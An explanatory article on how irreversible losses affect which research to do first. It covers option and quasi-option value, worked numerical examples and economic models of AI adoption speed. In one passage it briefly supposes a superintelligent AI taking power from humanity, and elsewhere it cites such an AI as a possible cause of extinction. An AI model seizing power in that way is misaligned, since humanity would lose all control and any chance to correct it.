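# The order of research when some losses cannot be undone, and its use in AI safety

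## Why does the order of research matter when a loss cannot be undone?

The order of research means which questions researchers investigate first when they lack the time, money or staff to investigate them all at once. In most fields, a poor order wastes some effort but does little other harm. A carmaker that learns of a fault after the sale, for example, can still recall the cars. But when a mistake is permanent, a correct answer that arrives afterwards may be no use, so what people find out first determines which dangers they can still avoid.

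Much of the theory comes from environmental economics. In the 1970s, economists asked how a government should decide whether to develop a forest or a valley when it does not yet know what the place is worth and could not restore it afterwards. Lawyers also took up this problem, and from about 2000 so did philosophers who study risks to humanity as a whole. It now comes up in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

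### Irreversible choices and unrecoverable losses

An irreversible choice permanently removes options from everyone who decides later. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, illustrate this with the geysers of Yellowstone National Park. American law reserves the park for visitors and science, but a later Congress could repeal that law and build geothermal power stations there. The stations would draw off the superheated water and lower the pressure underground until the geysers stopped, and there is no technical way to restart them. Only preservation therefore keeps both uses open. Building the stations would be irreversible even if it turned out to be a good choice because the electricity was worth more than the geysers.

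An unrecoverable loss is a harm that no later effort or money can reverse. Human extinction is the plainest example. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) distinguishes between endurable risks, whose victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal risks, which kill or permanently cripple them. He classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from it. An unrecoverable loss doesn't have to involve extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives two other examples, a worldwide totalitarian regime that never ends and a superintelligent AI that takes power from humanity but keeps some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas.

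Irreversible choices and unrecoverable losses overlap, but they are not the same. A couple who marry where the law makes divorce nearly impossible have made an irreversible choice, but they may be very happy with it. An asteroid could cause an unrecoverable loss that nobody chose.

Both are also matters of degree. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, since time runs one way and an afternoon spent on tennis cannot be recovered. People usually call a loss irreversible when restoration would be impossible, or so slow and expensive that it is impossible in practice. Engineers can demolish a dam, for instance, but Fisher and Krutilla explain that the sediment stays on the valley floor and supports a different set of plants and animals. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*,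 also counts a loss as irreparable when people can do something to restore the earlier state, but not enough.

Permanence alone is not a reason for alarm either. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, as Sunstein remarks, but it doesn't call for a special policy. The size of the loss matters, and so does whose options it removes. Fisher and Krutilla compare the death of one animal with the death of the last breeding pair of a species. Both losses are permanent, but only the second takes something away from everyone who comes later. They treat business investment in the same way. A firm that builds too large a factory cannot get its money back, but the effect on the economy as a whole is very small.

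Waiting can also cause losses that cannot be undone. People can reverse a decision to wait, but they cannot bring back those who died in the meantime. *Clinical and economic impact of the availability of innovative therapies* estimates that 8,694 deaths among men with advanced lung cancer in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico could have been avoided if those countries had approved new treatments as early as the United States did. The estimate is based on a statistical relation between the number of treatments on the market and the death rate, so it depends on the assumption that the treatments caused the difference. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* calculates that each year cut from the time between a cancer drug's discovery and its approval could have saved a median of 79,920 life-years worldwide per drug. That calculation uses 27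 trials in which the drug prolonged survival, so it captures the harm from delaying drugs that work but not the harm from rushing drugs that do not.

The same argument appears in the debate about AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, some of which a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) might remove. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it, death from the disease becomes more likely with every month of delay. The daily figure counts all deaths, so it is an upper limit on the deaths that a day's delay could cause, not an estimate of them. Still, Bostrom is right that delay can also cause permanent losses, and a comparison that counts only the permanent losses from going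 ahead is incomplete.

### Value of information and hazard

Two quantities recur in any discussion of what to study first. The value of information is how much better the expected outcome is when a result is known before the decision, compared with deciding without it. (An expected outcome is the average over everything that might happen, with each possibility weighted by its probability.) In symbols, if *a* stands for the available actions, *r* for the possible results of a study and *u* for the worth of what follows, then

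value of information = E*ᵣ*[ max*ₐ* E(*u* | *a*, *r*) ] − max*ₐ* E(*u* | *a*).

The first term is the value of the best action for each result, averaged over the possible results. The second is the value of the best single action chosen without seeing a result. If every possible result would lead to the same action, the two terms are equal and the study is worth nothing for that decision. It is also worth nothing if the result comes after the action.

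*Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a handbook from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), states that delaying a decision gains nothing if the missing knowledge will never arrive. If it will arrive, economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open until then quasi-option value.

Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Actuaries use the same idea for individual deaths. Bostrom takes the yearly death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent, and calculates that someone who kept that rate for life could expect to live roughly 1/0.0007, or 1,400, more years. But small hazards accumulate. At a hazard of 1 per cent a month, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 89 per cent over one year and only about 30 per cent over ten.

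### What "ordering" covers

In the simplest case, ordering means choosing which project to do first. Suppose a society lives with that hazard of 1 per cent a month and has two six-month projects to complete, one after the other. One will halve the hazard once finished, and the other will make some product cheaper. If the safety project goes first, the chance of catastrophe during the year is 8.6 per cent. If it goes second, the chance is 11.4 per cent. The projects, staff and total effort are the same in both cases, but doing the safety project first halves the hazard for the second six months.

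The order of research also includes whether it comes before or after a commitment. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss the "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in a proposed project. According to Sunstein, the courts have insisted that agencies prepare the study early enough to consider it before they commit themselves, so even a good study would not meet the requirement if it came later.

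"Research first" can mean delaying either a dangerous step or a protective one. For a dam or a new drug, it means delaying the dangerous step, but for climate change it has often meant delaying protection. Sunstein calls this second policy "wait and learn" and contrasts it with "act, then learn", under which governments cut emissions early and adjust as the science improves. He favours acting first on climate change because some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but he concedes that money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered either. Which order is better depends partly on what happens to the danger during the research.

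Finally, ordering research includes leaving some questions for later. Sometimes people defer a question deliberately because they expect later researchers to have better tools. Often a team defers questions without deciding to, because it has filled its year with other work.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm has developed a technology that has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. Releasing it gains 20 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is dangerous, and the loss is permanent. The units do not matter. If the firm releases the technology untested, the expected outcome is

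0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 19 − 50 = −31.

Never releasing it is worth 0, so a firm with no further information should keep it in the laboratory.

Now suppose the firm can run a test that costs 1, finds the danger 80 per cent of the time when there is one, and gives no false alarms. The firm releases the technology only if the test finds nothing. A safe technology always passes, which contributes 0.95 × 20 = 19. A dangerous one is released with probability 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, which subtracts 10 on average. In the remaining 4 cases in 100, the test finds the danger and the firm does not release the technology, which contributes 0. The total is 19 − 10 − 1 = 8.

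If the firm released first and tested afterwards, it would take the whole gamble, with an expected value of −31, and then pay 1 more for the test. The test would be just as accurate, but its value would be zero because the result could no longer change any decision.

Suppose instead that the damage can be repaired, and that the harm and the repair together amount to a loss of 100. Releasing untested is then worth 19 − 5 = 14, and testing first is worth 19 − 1 − 1 = 17.

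| | Permanent loss of 1,000 | Repairable loss of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Release untested | −31 | 14 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Test first | 8 | 17 |
| What testing first adds over the best alternative | 8 | 3 |

The test adds 8 over the best alternative when the loss is permanent and 3 when it is not. These figures are the value of the information, 9 and 4, minus 1 for running the test. If people suffer while the technology goes unused, the test is still worthwhile as long as the harm from the delay is less than 8 in the first case or 3 in the second.

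The test helps in different ways in the two columns. When the firm can repair the damage, it would release the technology even without the test, and the test helps by stopping the 4 releases in 100 that would each have caused a loss of 100. When the loss is permanent, the firm would not release the technology without the test, so the test helps by allowing release after a clean result. Release is worth the risk only if the chance of danger is below about 2 per cent (20/1,020), and a clean result lowers that chance from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. Safety research therefore makes the technology usable in this case, though developers may not usually think of it that way.

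The quality of the test also matters more when the loss is permanent. A test that found the danger only half the time would still add 1.5 if the loss were repairable. If the loss were permanent, a clean result would leave a 2.6 per cent chance of danger, so the firm should hold back whatever the test showed, and the money would be wasted. At a price of 1, the test has to find at least 64 per cent of dangers to pay for itself when the loss is permanent, but only 20 per cent when it is repairable. A permanent loss therefore makes a good test more valuable and a mediocre one worthless, at least if the firm behaves sensibly. A firm that released after any clean result would do worse with the mediocre test than with no test.

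The example assumes that the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent are known, but for a new kind of technology both may be little better than guesses. It also leaves out that a firm that skips the test and suffers the repairable loss learns something it can use in designing its next product. Much of engineering and medicine has advanced in this way. Bostrom argues that trial and error is unworkable for risks to the survival of humanity, because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors" of that kind. He allows that scientists can learn something about the terrible events from milder ones, as they use small meteor impacts to help estimate the chance of a large one, but he finds no precedent for most of the serious risks.

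AI presents all of these difficulties. Some of the outcomes people fear from it would be permanent. In 2002, Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes of extinction, and *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a handover of control to AI as a moment that might fix the distribution of power indefinitely. There are also few researchers. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) roughly estimates that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Nobody knows how long they have to find the answers they need.

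## When does the chance of learning more justify holding back?

Waiting has drawbacks, but in 1974 economists worked out a reason to wait when a choice is permanent and people will know more later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began with their colleague Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain quantities as certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. All three concluded that analysts who replace an uncertain benefit with its average will recommend too many irreversible projects, because the average leaves out people's ability to change their plans once they know more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admitted that generations of cost-benefit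 analysts, including himself, had made this mistake.

### The two-period model

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, consider an authority that must decide whether to develop a piece of wild land, either now or in the next period. They assume that development is permanent and that the authority develops either all of the land or none of it. They also assume that the authority knows what it would gain from development in the first period but not in the second, and that it learns the second-period gain before that period begins, whether or not it has developed the land. That last assumption suits research on wild plants but not, for example, the question of how much oil lies under a seabed, which may take drilling to answer.

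Let B₁(1) and B₁(0) be the net benefits in the first period with and without development. Let B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ) be the same for the second period, where θ stands for whatever is uncertain. E means the average over the possible values of θ. The authority has these options:

develop now = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

wait and learn = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

wait without learning = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

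If the truth will come out in time, the authority should wait whenever the second line is larger than the first. The quasi-option value is the second line minus the third, or

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

This can never be negative, because an authority that knows θ can always make the choice it would have made without knowing it, and so does at least as well in every case. (The same result follows from Jensen's inequality.) The first line, the value of developing now, is the same with or without learning, because learning about a valley cannot change anything once the authority has developed it. The prospect of learning therefore makes waiting more attractive.

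Suppose that developing a valley yields 10 this year. Next year the development will be worth either +20 or −30, with equal chance, and the authority will learn which before it has to decide again. An undeveloped valley yields 0. Developing now is worth

10 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 30 = 5.

If the authority waits and learns nothing, it will not develop, because development next year is worth −5 on average, so waiting is worth 0. If it waits and learns which case holds, it will develop only in the good case, so waiting is worth ½ × 20 = 10. The quasi-option value is the difference, 10. Developing now is worth 5, so the authority should wait if it expects to learn which case holds and develop now if it expects to learn nothing.

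Learning alone would not justify waiting. If the authority could remove the development next year at no cost, it should build at once, collect the 10, and remove the development if the bad case occurs, a plan worth 20.

The argument doesn't depend on risk aversion either. These figures are all averages, and an authority that cared only about averages would still wait, since waiting lets it avoid the −30. This is why Arrow and Fisher put "quasi" in front of "option value". Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that Burton Weisbrod introduced "option value" in 1964 for the extra value that people place on keeping a good available when they are unsure of its future supply or their own future demand. Later research traced that extra value to risk aversion.

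Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the quantity as a shadow tax on development, a notional charge that would lead an authority that ignored future learning to choose correctly. Without the charge, such an authority would develop the valley whenever the first-year yield was above 5. A charge of 10 raises that threshold to 15, the correct level. Arrow and Fisher never held that people should avoid every irreversible project. If the valley would yield 18 in its first year, for example, the authority should develop it now, even though there is an even chance that it will regret doing so.

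Like the firm's safety test, a study of the valley has to be accurate enough to change the decision. A study that gave the right answer four times in five would make waiting worth only 5, the same as developing now. Graham-Tomasi shows that the quasi-option value is positive only if some possible results are good news and others are bad.

### How much is the study worth?

In the valley, the quasi-option value differs from the value of information. The authority would develop and get 5 without the study, but would wait and get 10 with it. The value of the information is therefore 5, while the quasi-option value is 10. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) examines how the two are related. The quasi-option value is a conditional value of information, namely the value of the news to an authority that has not developed yet. Fisher and Hanemann show that it is never smaller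 than the ordinary value of information, and that it is larger whenever an authority that expected no news would have developed.

The difference matters when setting a research budget. The most the authority should pay for the study is 5. If it paid 7, it would end up with 3, which is less than it could get by building straight away. Analysts also cannot estimate the quasi-option value separately and add it to the other benefits of a wild valley. Fisher and Hanemann agree with one of their critics, the economist Freeman, that the value is a result of analysing the whole decision and cannot be used as an input.

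Business economists arrived at a similar idea. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) noted that firms usually cannot recover what they have invested, but can often delay investing until they know more about prices and costs. In a 1994 book, he and Avinash Dixit measured the value of being able to delay as the value of the best plan for a firm that can wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan for a firm that must invest now or never. The table applies both measures to the valley, with different first-year yields.

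| First-year yield | Develop now | Wait and learn | Better choice | Quasi-option value | Dixit and Pindyck's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 10 | wait | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | wait | 10 | 5 |
| 18 | 13 | 10 | develop | 10 | 0 |

The quasi-option value stays at 10 because it depends only on what the authority would gain from the news if it waited. Dixit and Pindyck's value falls to zero once waiting is no longer the better choice. Their value can also be the larger of the two because, unlike the quasi-option value, it includes gains from postponing a project that don't depend on learning anything, such as savings when building costs are falling.

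Fisher argued in 1997 that Dixit and Pindyck's option value and the quasi-option value were formally equivalent. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Mensink and Requate found a mistake in his proof in 2005, and Fisher conceded that the values coincide only in special cases. They differ in Dixit and Pindyck's own example, a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget per period. A widget sells for 200 now and will sell for either 100 or 300 in every later period, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Investing now is worth 600, waiting without learning is worth 545, and waiting with learning is worth 773. Dixit and Pindyck's value is 173, the gain from waiting with learning over investing now, and the quasi-option value is 227, the gain over waiting without learning.

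The 2015 paper concludes that the quasi-option value has only limited use in applied work. That is probably right for a firm that wants to know what its freedom to delay is worth. But someone who wants to know how much of the case for waiting depends on research needs the quasi-option value, which excludes the other reasons for delay.

### When the choice is how much

Once the authority has developed the valley, news about it is worthless. But many decisions are about an amount, such as how much of a chemical to use, and people can use the news whatever amount they have chosen. The prospect of learning then favours restraint only if the news is worth more to people who have held back. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives this condition, that the value of information rises with flexibility, as sufficient. Graham-Tomasi notes that, without further assumptions, the quasi-option value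 can be positive or negative.

Larry Epstein published a general test in 1980, which *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates. The test is based on how using one more unit of the chemical today changes the best outcome people can reach later. That change depends on what they believe by then. Better research spreads those later beliefs out, so that people who would have stayed at 50–50 may end up at 90–10 or 10–90. If the effect of the extra unit, averaged over the spread-out beliefs, is worse than its effect at 50–50, people should use less today, and if it is better, they should use more. Mathematically, for learning to favour restraint, the slope of the value function with respect to today's choice must be concave in the probabilities.

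Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied the test to a substance that may turn out to be toxic. Their examples include carbon dioxide and asbestos. People consume the substance in two periods, and between them scientists learn more about how harmful it is. Some of the first period's consumption persists in the environment or the body, and the damage is proportional to the accumulated total.

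Better science has two opposite effects on consumption in the first period. People expect to manage the danger better later, which makes them better off overall and gives them less reason to hold back today. But how much they consume later will depend on what the scientists find, and this added uncertainty is a reason to consume less now.

Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Economists measure risk aversion by A = −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence, the motive to save against an uncertain future, by P = −*v*‴/*v*″, where *v*(*c*) is the utility, or worth, of consuming an amount *c*. Gollier and colleagues find that better information reduces early consumption only if prudence is greater than twice risk aversion, P > 2A. For the common family of utility functions with *v*′(*c*) = *c*^(−γ), A is γ/*c* and P is (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition becomes γ < 1. At γ = 1, which is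 logarithmic utility, better information does not change early consumption.

That condition may not hold, since Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100. They also note that many climate models used logarithmic utility, and suggest this may be why the modellers found that learning hardly affected the best policy.

Gollier and colleagues then added an irreversibility constraint, under which people cannot remove the substance faster than it decays. On its own, this constraint always favours lower consumption in the first period. In their simulation, news moves people's beliefs from 50–50 to 70–30 one way or the other. With γ = 0.5, the prospect of this news cut early consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint and to less than 2 with it. With γ = 2, the two effects opposed each other, and slightly better information sometimes lowered consumption and sometimes raised it.

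Narain and colleagues object that P > 2A is sufficient for learning to favour restraint but not necessary. The two groups are partly addressing different questions. Gollier and colleagues want a guarantee that covers every possible improvement in information, and the condition is necessary for that guarantee. Narain and colleagues point out that learning may still favour restraint in a particular case without such a guarantee, and the simulation with γ = 2 supports this.

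Narain and colleagues accept some exceptions. In one, a saver will learn the rate of return before deciding how much to keep invested. Saving more now would leave more choices open, but a saver who strongly dislikes uneven spending over time will save less, because learning the rate should already improve the later years. They regard such exceptions as special and probably unimportant in practice. Gollier and Treich, by contrast, write that the advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty has a "weak economic basis" once other effects are taken into account.

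The 1974 result holds regardless of people's attitudes to risk when the decision is yes-or-no and the information will arrive whatever is decided. Someone who uses it to argue for a slower pace or a smaller amount has more to prove.

### Money spent on precaution is also gone

So far only development has been treated as permanent, but spending on protection is often irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's 1996 observation that a country cannot quickly get rid of its pollution-control equipment if it later learns that the damage is low. In his model, this made early precaution the wrong policy. They also report that Alistair and David Ulph found in 1997 that the prospect of learning could justify higher emissions now, even in a textbook model of global warming.

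A polluted lake shows how the two kinds of irreversibility compete. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes lakes in which sewage feeds algae and the trout disappear. The trout may not return even after the water is clean, because a less desirable fish has taken their place.

The prospect of learning can be a reason to delay a precaution. Suppose there is an even chance that a discharge is harmful. If it is, it does damage of 10 this year and 20 next year unless a treatment plant stops it. The plant costs 12 and has no resale value. Never building it leads to average damage of 15, so a government that expects to learn nothing should build now. But if biologists will find out by next year whether the discharge is harmful, the government can wait and build only if it is. The average cost is then ½ × (10 + 12) = 11, which is less than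 the 12 it costs to build now.

That calculation leaves out any lasting harm from the delay. Let *k* be the chance that a harmful discharge destroys the trout for good in the first year, so that the plant would come too late to prevent next year's damage of 20. Waiting then costs 11 + 4*k*, and the government should build now if *k* is above ¼. If it could rent a plant for 6 a year and return it, acting now would cost 6 + ½ × 6 = 9 and waiting would cost 8 + 7*k*, so it should act now if *k* is above ⅐. A smaller risk of permanent damage justifies a precaution when the precaution is easy to undo.

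Sunstein turns this into a general objection. Almost every choice is irreversible in some respect. Building the plant, for example, uses money that can't be recovered, while waiting may mean losing the trout. Irreversibility alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to act or hold back.

Fisher and Hanemann's work on the lake gives the best reply. They compare what the coming information would be worth after each choice. If delay does no lasting harm (*k* = 0), the biologists' finding is worth nothing to a government that has already bought the plant. It is worth 4 to one that has waited, because it lowers the average cost from 15 to 11, so the chance of learning is a reason to wait. Suppose instead that the government can rent the plant and that a year's harmful discharge is certain to destroy the trout (*k* = 1). The finding then comes too late to help a government that has waited.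 Learning favours renting at once, because the finding is worth 3 to a government that has rented: half the time it can hand the plant back and save the second year's rent of 6.

Accepting this reply means giving up any general presumption in favour of caution, which concedes a good deal to Sunstein. But the reply does provide a way to work out whether the prospect of learning favours holding back or going ahead in a given case. When the possible loss is human extinction, it strongly favours holding back, because nobody would be left to use any later finding, whereas people who had only delayed could still use most of them. The losses from delay still have to be weighed against this.

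### Someone has to do the research

In the two-period model, knowledge arrives by itself. Fisher and Hanemann themselves call this unrealistic, since information usually costs money and has to be sought out. Graham-Tomasi also notes that how much people learn depends on how much they spend on research.

Fisher and Hanemann use a wild relative of maize to show how much the chance of learning can be worth. Botanists found the plant during a deliberate search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. It grows back every year without replanting, and breeders might be able to give maize the same trait. Using partly invented figures, Fisher and Hanemann put the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.111 billion and those of preserving it at $0.763 billion. The quasi-option value still came to $0.328 billion, so development should wait unless its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation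 by more than that amount. That value depends on people continuing to study the plant. If nobody did, preserving the land would keep the option open, but nobody would learn whether to use it.

The same applies to the valley, where building now is worth 5. If there is only some chance *p* that anyone will carry out the study, waiting is worth 10*p*, so the authority should wait only if the study is more likely than not to happen. A ban on development with no research behind it would give up the 5 and gain nothing in return. A pause in AI development during which nobody does the safety research would likewise give up the benefits of developing now without gaining anything.

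The decision must also still be open when the result arrives. Suppose the study is certain to happen, but after a bad result there is only a chance *r* that the authority will hold back. It may have signed contracts by then, or a rival may build in the valley regardless. Waiting is then worth 15*r* − 5, which is more than 5 only if *r* is above two-thirds. If a bad result would never stop the project, waiting is worth −5, because the authority gives up a year's income of 10 and still faces the same gamble.

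## What if the missing knowledge comes only from going ahead?

The two-period model assumes that the authority will learn what the valley is worth whether or not it develops the land. Freeman's 1984 criticism of quasi-option value included a case where the authority can learn this only by developing some of the land. The economists Miller and Lad made the same point independently that year, and Fisher and Hanemann accepted it in their reply. They call knowledge that comes from development itself "dependent learning", and knowledge that comes with time or from separate research "independent learning". They write that if people can learn only by developing, it takes no algebra to see that the case for some development becomes stronger.

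How much development makes sense depends on how much of it people need in order to learn. Take the same valley, which yields 10 this year and either +20 or −30 next year, with equal chance. Suppose that the authority can now develop any fraction *c* of it, and that it learns nothing if it develops none. Freeman assumed that any development at all, however small, reveals the answer. The authority can then develop *c* this year and the rest next year only in the good case, which is worth

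10*c* + ½ × 20 − ½ × 30*c* = 10 − 5*c*.

Developing a tenth of the valley is worth 9.5, compared with 5 for developing all of it and 0 for leaving it alone. The authority should take a first step, but make it as small as possible.

Suppose instead that the chance of learning the answer equals the fraction developed. The value is then 15*c* − 10*c*², so developing a tenth is worth only 1.4. The best plan is to develop three-quarters of the valley at once, which is worth only 5.6, hardly more than developing everything. A small early step is a good idea only if people can learn a lot from it.

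Fisher and Hanemann also asked whether development is the only way to learn. It may be for oil under the seabed. But they thought separate research could supply the missing knowledge in most of the decisions to which economists had applied quasi-option value, because the main uncertainty was about the environment, not the profits. They were writing about conservation, and they said evidence has to settle the question in each case.

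### When is a pilot worth its risk?

In the earlier example of the firm, releasing the technology gained 20 if it was safe and permanently lost 1,000 in the 5 per cent of cases where it was dangerous. A laboratory test made the project worth 8.

Suppose the firm has no laboratory test and can learn only from a pilot, a release to a small number of users. Like the test, the pilot finds the danger 80 per cent of the time and gives no false alarms. It costs nothing to run, but it can do harm if the technology is dangerous.

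In the first version, a dangerous pilot does harm of 20. If the firm goes on to a full release whenever the pilot finds nothing, the expected outcome is

0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 20 − 0.05 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 19 − 1 − 10 = 8.

This is as good as the laboratory test, with an average harm of 1 in place of the fee of 1.

In the second version, a dangerous pilot has a 30 per cent chance of causing the full loss of 1,000. If it does not, it finds the danger 80 per cent of the time, as before. The expected outcome is then

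0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 0.30 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 19 − 15 − 7 = −3.

Abandoning the technology is worth 0, which is better for the firm than running the second pilot. But the second pilot is still much better than an untested release, which is worth −31, so someone who compared only those two options would wrongly recommend the pilot.

A pilot therefore helps only if it is less dangerous than full release, and usually much less. In this example, the chance that a dangerous pilot causes the full loss must be below 22.5 per cent. Even a pilot that always revealed the danger would not be worth running if that chance were above 38 per cent. Shrinking the pilot does not necessarily help, because a smaller pilot may also reveal less. If the chance of the full loss fell to 10 per cent but the pilot revealed the danger only half the time, running it and then releasing if no danger appeared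 would be worth −8.5.

Business advice on pilots usually assumes that the pilot is harmless. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a company that can install an AI system throughout its business now, run a pilot, or wait. If it waits, the company sees how good AI becomes before paying for installation, but learns nothing about using AI in its own work. A pilot builds that skill, and is better than waiting when it costs no more than the average gain the skill will bring to the later decision, discounted to the present. In one of Tewari's illustrative cases, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate installation −0.098. If the installed system could absorb 80 per cent of later improvements in AI instead of 20 per cent, immediate installation would be the best choice, worth 0.358.

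Greater uncertainty about future AI makes both piloting and waiting more valuable in this model, because the company can decline to go further if the technology disappoints. But Tewari, who works at an investment firm focused on AI, assumes that a company that abandons its pilot loses only what it spent. That assumption is reasonable for a trial of office software, but not for one that might cause a permanent loss to people outside the company.

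### How fast should a new technology spread?

In practice, people choose how widely and how quickly to adopt a technology, and economists have begun to model this choice for AI. Their recommendations differ largely because they make different assumptions about where knowledge comes from.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that the missing knowledge comes with time. In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one and can spread through every sector of the economy. It may also turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it has a constant chance λ of arriving each year, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. When it arrives, each sector using the technology has a probability η of being unable to switch back. Society cares only about average outcomes, not the risk itself.

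Let μ be the current belief that a disaster will come. As the years pass without one, that belief falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). A sector should adopt the new technology once

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη [ *Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ) ].

Here *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the qualities of the new and old technologies, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The output and damage per unit of the new technology's quality are α and *d*. The left side is what the sector gains by using the new technology now. The right side is the chance of a disaster from which the sector cannot retreat, multiplied by what it would then lose.

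The sectors where a disaster would do least damage should therefore adopt first. In one numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. If none has arrived after 20 years, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

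Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. The damage it could do grows with its abilities, and when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of their total value. The result holds only when a disaster would do more damage than the technology produces, and it depends on how much weight people give to the distant future. The faster case assumes growth of 3.8 per cent a year and a discount rate of 4 per cent. Adoption in this model falls to zero as growth approaches the discount rate, so the 60 years should not be read as a forecast.

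The assumption about learning is at least as important. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by saying that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widely used. They accept that early adoption might teach people more or raise the risk, and they leave experiments in a few sectors to later research.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that a planner can learn whether AI is harmful only by adopting it. In each of the model's two periods, the planner chooses a level of adoption *x* between 0 and 1. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals that period's *x*.

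Take *b* = 1, *d* = 5 and a second period that counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A planner who could never learn would adopt fully if μ was below 20 per cent and otherwise not at all. If the planner can learn from adoption and reverse it, full adoption is worthwhile up to

μ = (1 + 0.9) × 1 / (5 + 0.9 × 1) = 32 per cent.

Between 20 and 32 per cent, the planner expects to lose in the first period and accepts the loss in order to find out.

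If adoption is permanent, the same figures lead to full adoption only when μ is below about 12 per cent and to partial adoption from there up to about 23 per cent. At 15 per cent, for example, the planner should adopt 73 per cent of the way and see what happens, although without learning full adoption would be right. At 22 per cent the planner should go 44 per cent of the way, although without learning no adoption would be right. (The formulas printed in Gans's January 2024 draft give upper limits of 46 per cent for reversible adoption and 27 per cent for permanent adoption. These are too high, because on the payoffs in the same draft the planner would lose by adopting at those levels.)

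Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. The table shows how the chance to learn affects first-period adoption. An optimist is a planner who would adopt without the chance to learn, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| Source of knowledge | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Only adoption | More adoption | Less for an optimist, more for some pessimists |
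| Laboratory or time | No change | Less for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Gans concludes that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, but his model assumes that harm is proportional to use. In the model, a 10 per cent trial can do only 10 per cent of the damage of full adoption, so the planner never faces anything like the firm's second pilot. Gans says he is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and weak computer security, where the assumption is more plausible than it would be for extinction.

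*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that raises the level of a technology over time and can never lower it. The firm learns both as the level rises and as time passes, and the two kinds of knowledge may interact. For example, a side effect may become apparent only when the technology has been in wide use for long enough. The model also includes a regulator, who knows no more than the firm and usually less.

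Koh and Sanguanmoo study an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's level that the regulator revises as it learns. The regulator works out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself, and forbids the firm to go above it. Their first theorem shows that no other system of taxes or limits gives society a better result in the worst case. The worst case is taken over every way the firm might learn and every preference it might have, provided that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is biased only towards taking too much risk.

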